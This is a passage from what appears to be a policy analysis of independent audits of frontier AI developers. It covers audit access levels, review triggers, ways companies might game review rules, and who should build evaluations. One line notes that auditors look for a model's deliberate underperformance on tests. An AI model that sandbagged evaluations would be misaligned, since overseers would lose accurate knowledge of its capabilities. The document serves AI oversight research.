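| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
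| 2, moderate | Months | More of the model's workings, internal records and staff | Negligence and selective reporting of results | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

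The first level is poorly suited to a risk without a validated test, because it relies mainly on standard tests and the company's own statements. At the second level, auditors repeat some of the company's evaluations, look for deliberate underperformance and ask staff how they made decisions. They could discover that a company had run five tests and reported only the most reassuring. A trigger for risks that cannot yet be measured well should therefore normally require at least the second level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and the first as the minimum for frontier AI generally.

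In the illustration, a $1 million review makes up about a tenth of the total cost, and the rest comes from blocking safe models. A deeper review with a higher fee could therefore cost less overall if it reduced false alarms.

The levels mainly describe how far outsiders can trust what a company says about itself. At the fourth level, auditors might establish that a company had not hidden any training runs but still not know whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

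### When a risk should leave review

A validated test makes a second check less valuable. Suppose the developer and the reviewer each missed only 5% of dangerous models, their errors were still independent, and false alarms were as common as before. Review would then be worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model was at least 36 times as harmful as blocking a safe one, up from seven times in the original illustration. Very severe risks might still justify a review.

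For other risks, a developer could return to self-certification if the panel had accepted a method for measuring the risk, the developer had applied it in full and the result was clear. Self-certification should then cover only that risk and only models within the range for which the panel had validated the method. A saturated test would not qualify.

The exit also needs to be reversible. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit should list the conditions on which its conclusions depend, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse if these change materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change is material. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a method can also lose its validity while the model stays the same, if new evidence reveals behaviour that the method misses. They report that leading developers release models about every two months on average, so annual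 checks of the methods could be too slow.

Removing a method from the approved list should be easier than adding one. Approving a method might require dozens of successful trials, but regulators could suspend it after it clearly misses one dangerous model. They could also send a random sample of self-certified models for independent review, which would reveal errors and discourage cheating.

### How companies could game the rule

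#### Adopting a weak standard

If the rule required only that a standard exist, developers could legally escape review by supporting a test that is easy to pass. To prevent this, the rule should require evidence of the test's error rate and approval of the test by people with no stake in the result. The regulator should also be able to restrict part of a standard, as the European Commission did for wireless payment devices.

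The temptation grows if passing brings other benefits. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a pilot programme in Connecticut gives verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A company that passes a weak test might then avoid both further review and some legal liability.

#### Dropping the risk from scope

A developer could classify a risk as too speculative to track, and OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable already allows something similar. A developer could also submit its safest product for review while using a more dangerous version internally. Brundage and colleagues call this second problem "portfolio blindness", in which an accurate audit of one system gives a misleading picture of the company.

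Lawmakers can counter the first tactic by listing the risks themselves and letting outsiders propose additions. They can counter the second by covering internal models and allowing reviewers to widen an investigation. An Ohio bill is riskier because it would let a licensed reviewer choose which risks to assess. A developer could then look for a reviewer that ignores its most serious problem.

#### Leaving measurement undeveloped

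A developer may prefer a vague review to a precise test that its model might fail. This is most likely if the reviewer can only advise, since the company could tolerate repeated criticism indefinitely. The rule would then trigger reviews without encouraging anyone to improve the tests.

Governments could counter this by making uncertainty a burden for developers, using compulsory safeguards instead of the capital charge in the Basel rules. They could also require developers to share data with researchers who are validating tests. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that companies would have to pay into, which would support shared methods as well as individual reviews.

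#### Choosing a friendly reviewer

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked the rating. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings. AI developers could look for favorable reviewers in the same way.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate administrator assign reviewers and pay them from the common fund. A developer could object to a reviewer only over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. Reviewers could not sell the developer other services, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids.

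The fund should be compulsory, because a voluntary one leaves power with the company. For example, Meta funds the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, but the board still depends on Meta for further money.

Independently selected auditors can still do careless work. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would set standards subject to the government's final approval. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

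### Automatic and discretionary triggers

A discretionary trigger can direct scarce reviewers to the most worrying models, and it avoids reviewing trivial updates. But someone has to decide to use it, often under commercial or political pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 25% on third-party replication of its evaluations, because the company promises such replication only when its leadership considers it necessary.

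A government can decide when a review is needed, instead of leaving the decision to the company. Britain's financial regulator, for example, can require an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense. This allows a review even when the company doesn't want one, but the regulator still has to recognise the problem, which is difficult if the available test results look reassuring.

An automatic trigger removes this decision, but its mistakes are more predictable. Brundage and colleagues note that any threshold will subject some low-risk companies to burdensome audits and miss some dangerous ones, and that a small company might abandon a product rather than pay for an audit. One remedy they mention is to have technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly. But that would make the rule discretionary again, and developers would lobby for exemptions.

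It might be better to require a short initial outside review of every model and let the reviewer decide how much further to go. A minor update might need only a few days. The regulator could add reviews but not waive the initial one. Reviewers would need clear criteria for stopping early, because an overworked reviewer could otherwise dismiss difficult cases.

Most American proposals use simpler triggers. The FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to undergo a review every six months, whatever the state of the tests. A fixed schedule is hard to game, but it leaves gaps between reviews, as the annual audits in Illinois do.

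### Review compared with safeguards and delay

Safeguards can reduce harm even when nobody knows which models are dangerous. Suppose they halve the expected harm from any dangerous model. In the illustration, the 20 dangerous models that the developer releases would then do as much damage as 10 without safeguards. That is slightly more damage than under independent review, which lets through eight, but less than under a review in which half of the misses have a shared cause, which lets through 12 or 13. Combining independent review with safeguards would cut the damage to the equivalent of four models without safeguards.

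Safeguards burden the users of every released model, including models that are safe, and filters on a public product don't stop a model from causing harm inside the company. Safeguards can also fail, so a review is often most useful for testing them.

Delay is more disruptive, because it would hold back all 875 models that the developer passed, including 855 safe ones. It prevents harm while it lasts, but afterwards the danger is the same unless researchers have improved the tests or the safeguards. Delay makes most sense for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's parameters. For other releases, a developer could add safeguards immediately, and the review could begin at the same time.

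### Which evaluations outsiders should run

Developers will always do much of the testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them, because a company's own staff know its systems best. Even if that is true, someone has to decide which work is too important to leave to the company.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, including aviation and nuclear power. Public bodies tended to be more involved when the potential harm was large and uncertain, the audit needed sensitive information and the company's claims were expensive to check. The paper recommends that governments take part directly in AI tests that examine critical risks and need deep access to a model. Private auditors under public oversight could examine a company's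 governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access.

According to the paper, auditors chosen by the company are suitable only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. Neither condition holds when measurement is immature, which supports independent review for such risks. However, the paper describes how other industries divide the work and does not measure how well those arrangements perform. It also estimates that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of public employees for AI audits.

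To decide who should create the tests, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues propose in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* first identifying who has the necessary skills, money, access and security clearance. Governments would then choose among these candidates based on speed, independence and whether outsiders could verify that the test works. The memo applies this method to three examples.

| Evaluation | Suggested developer | Main reason |
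|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, tested with deep access | Government institutes | The work may need classified information |
| Whether a model helps people use unclassified information to make a biological weapon | Outside groups with public funding, and possibly AI companies | The work needs rare expertise but little secret information |
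| Whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks, tested with ordinary access | Outside groups with public funding, and possibly AI companies | Expertise exists both inside and outside government |

AI companies would develop only tests that others can verify. This condition matters most when a new danger appears suddenly, because Thurnherr and colleagues would then have whoever can build a test fastest do it, and that may be the developer. An outside team could start using the developer's test immediately, while a second group built a different one to find dangers the first test missed.
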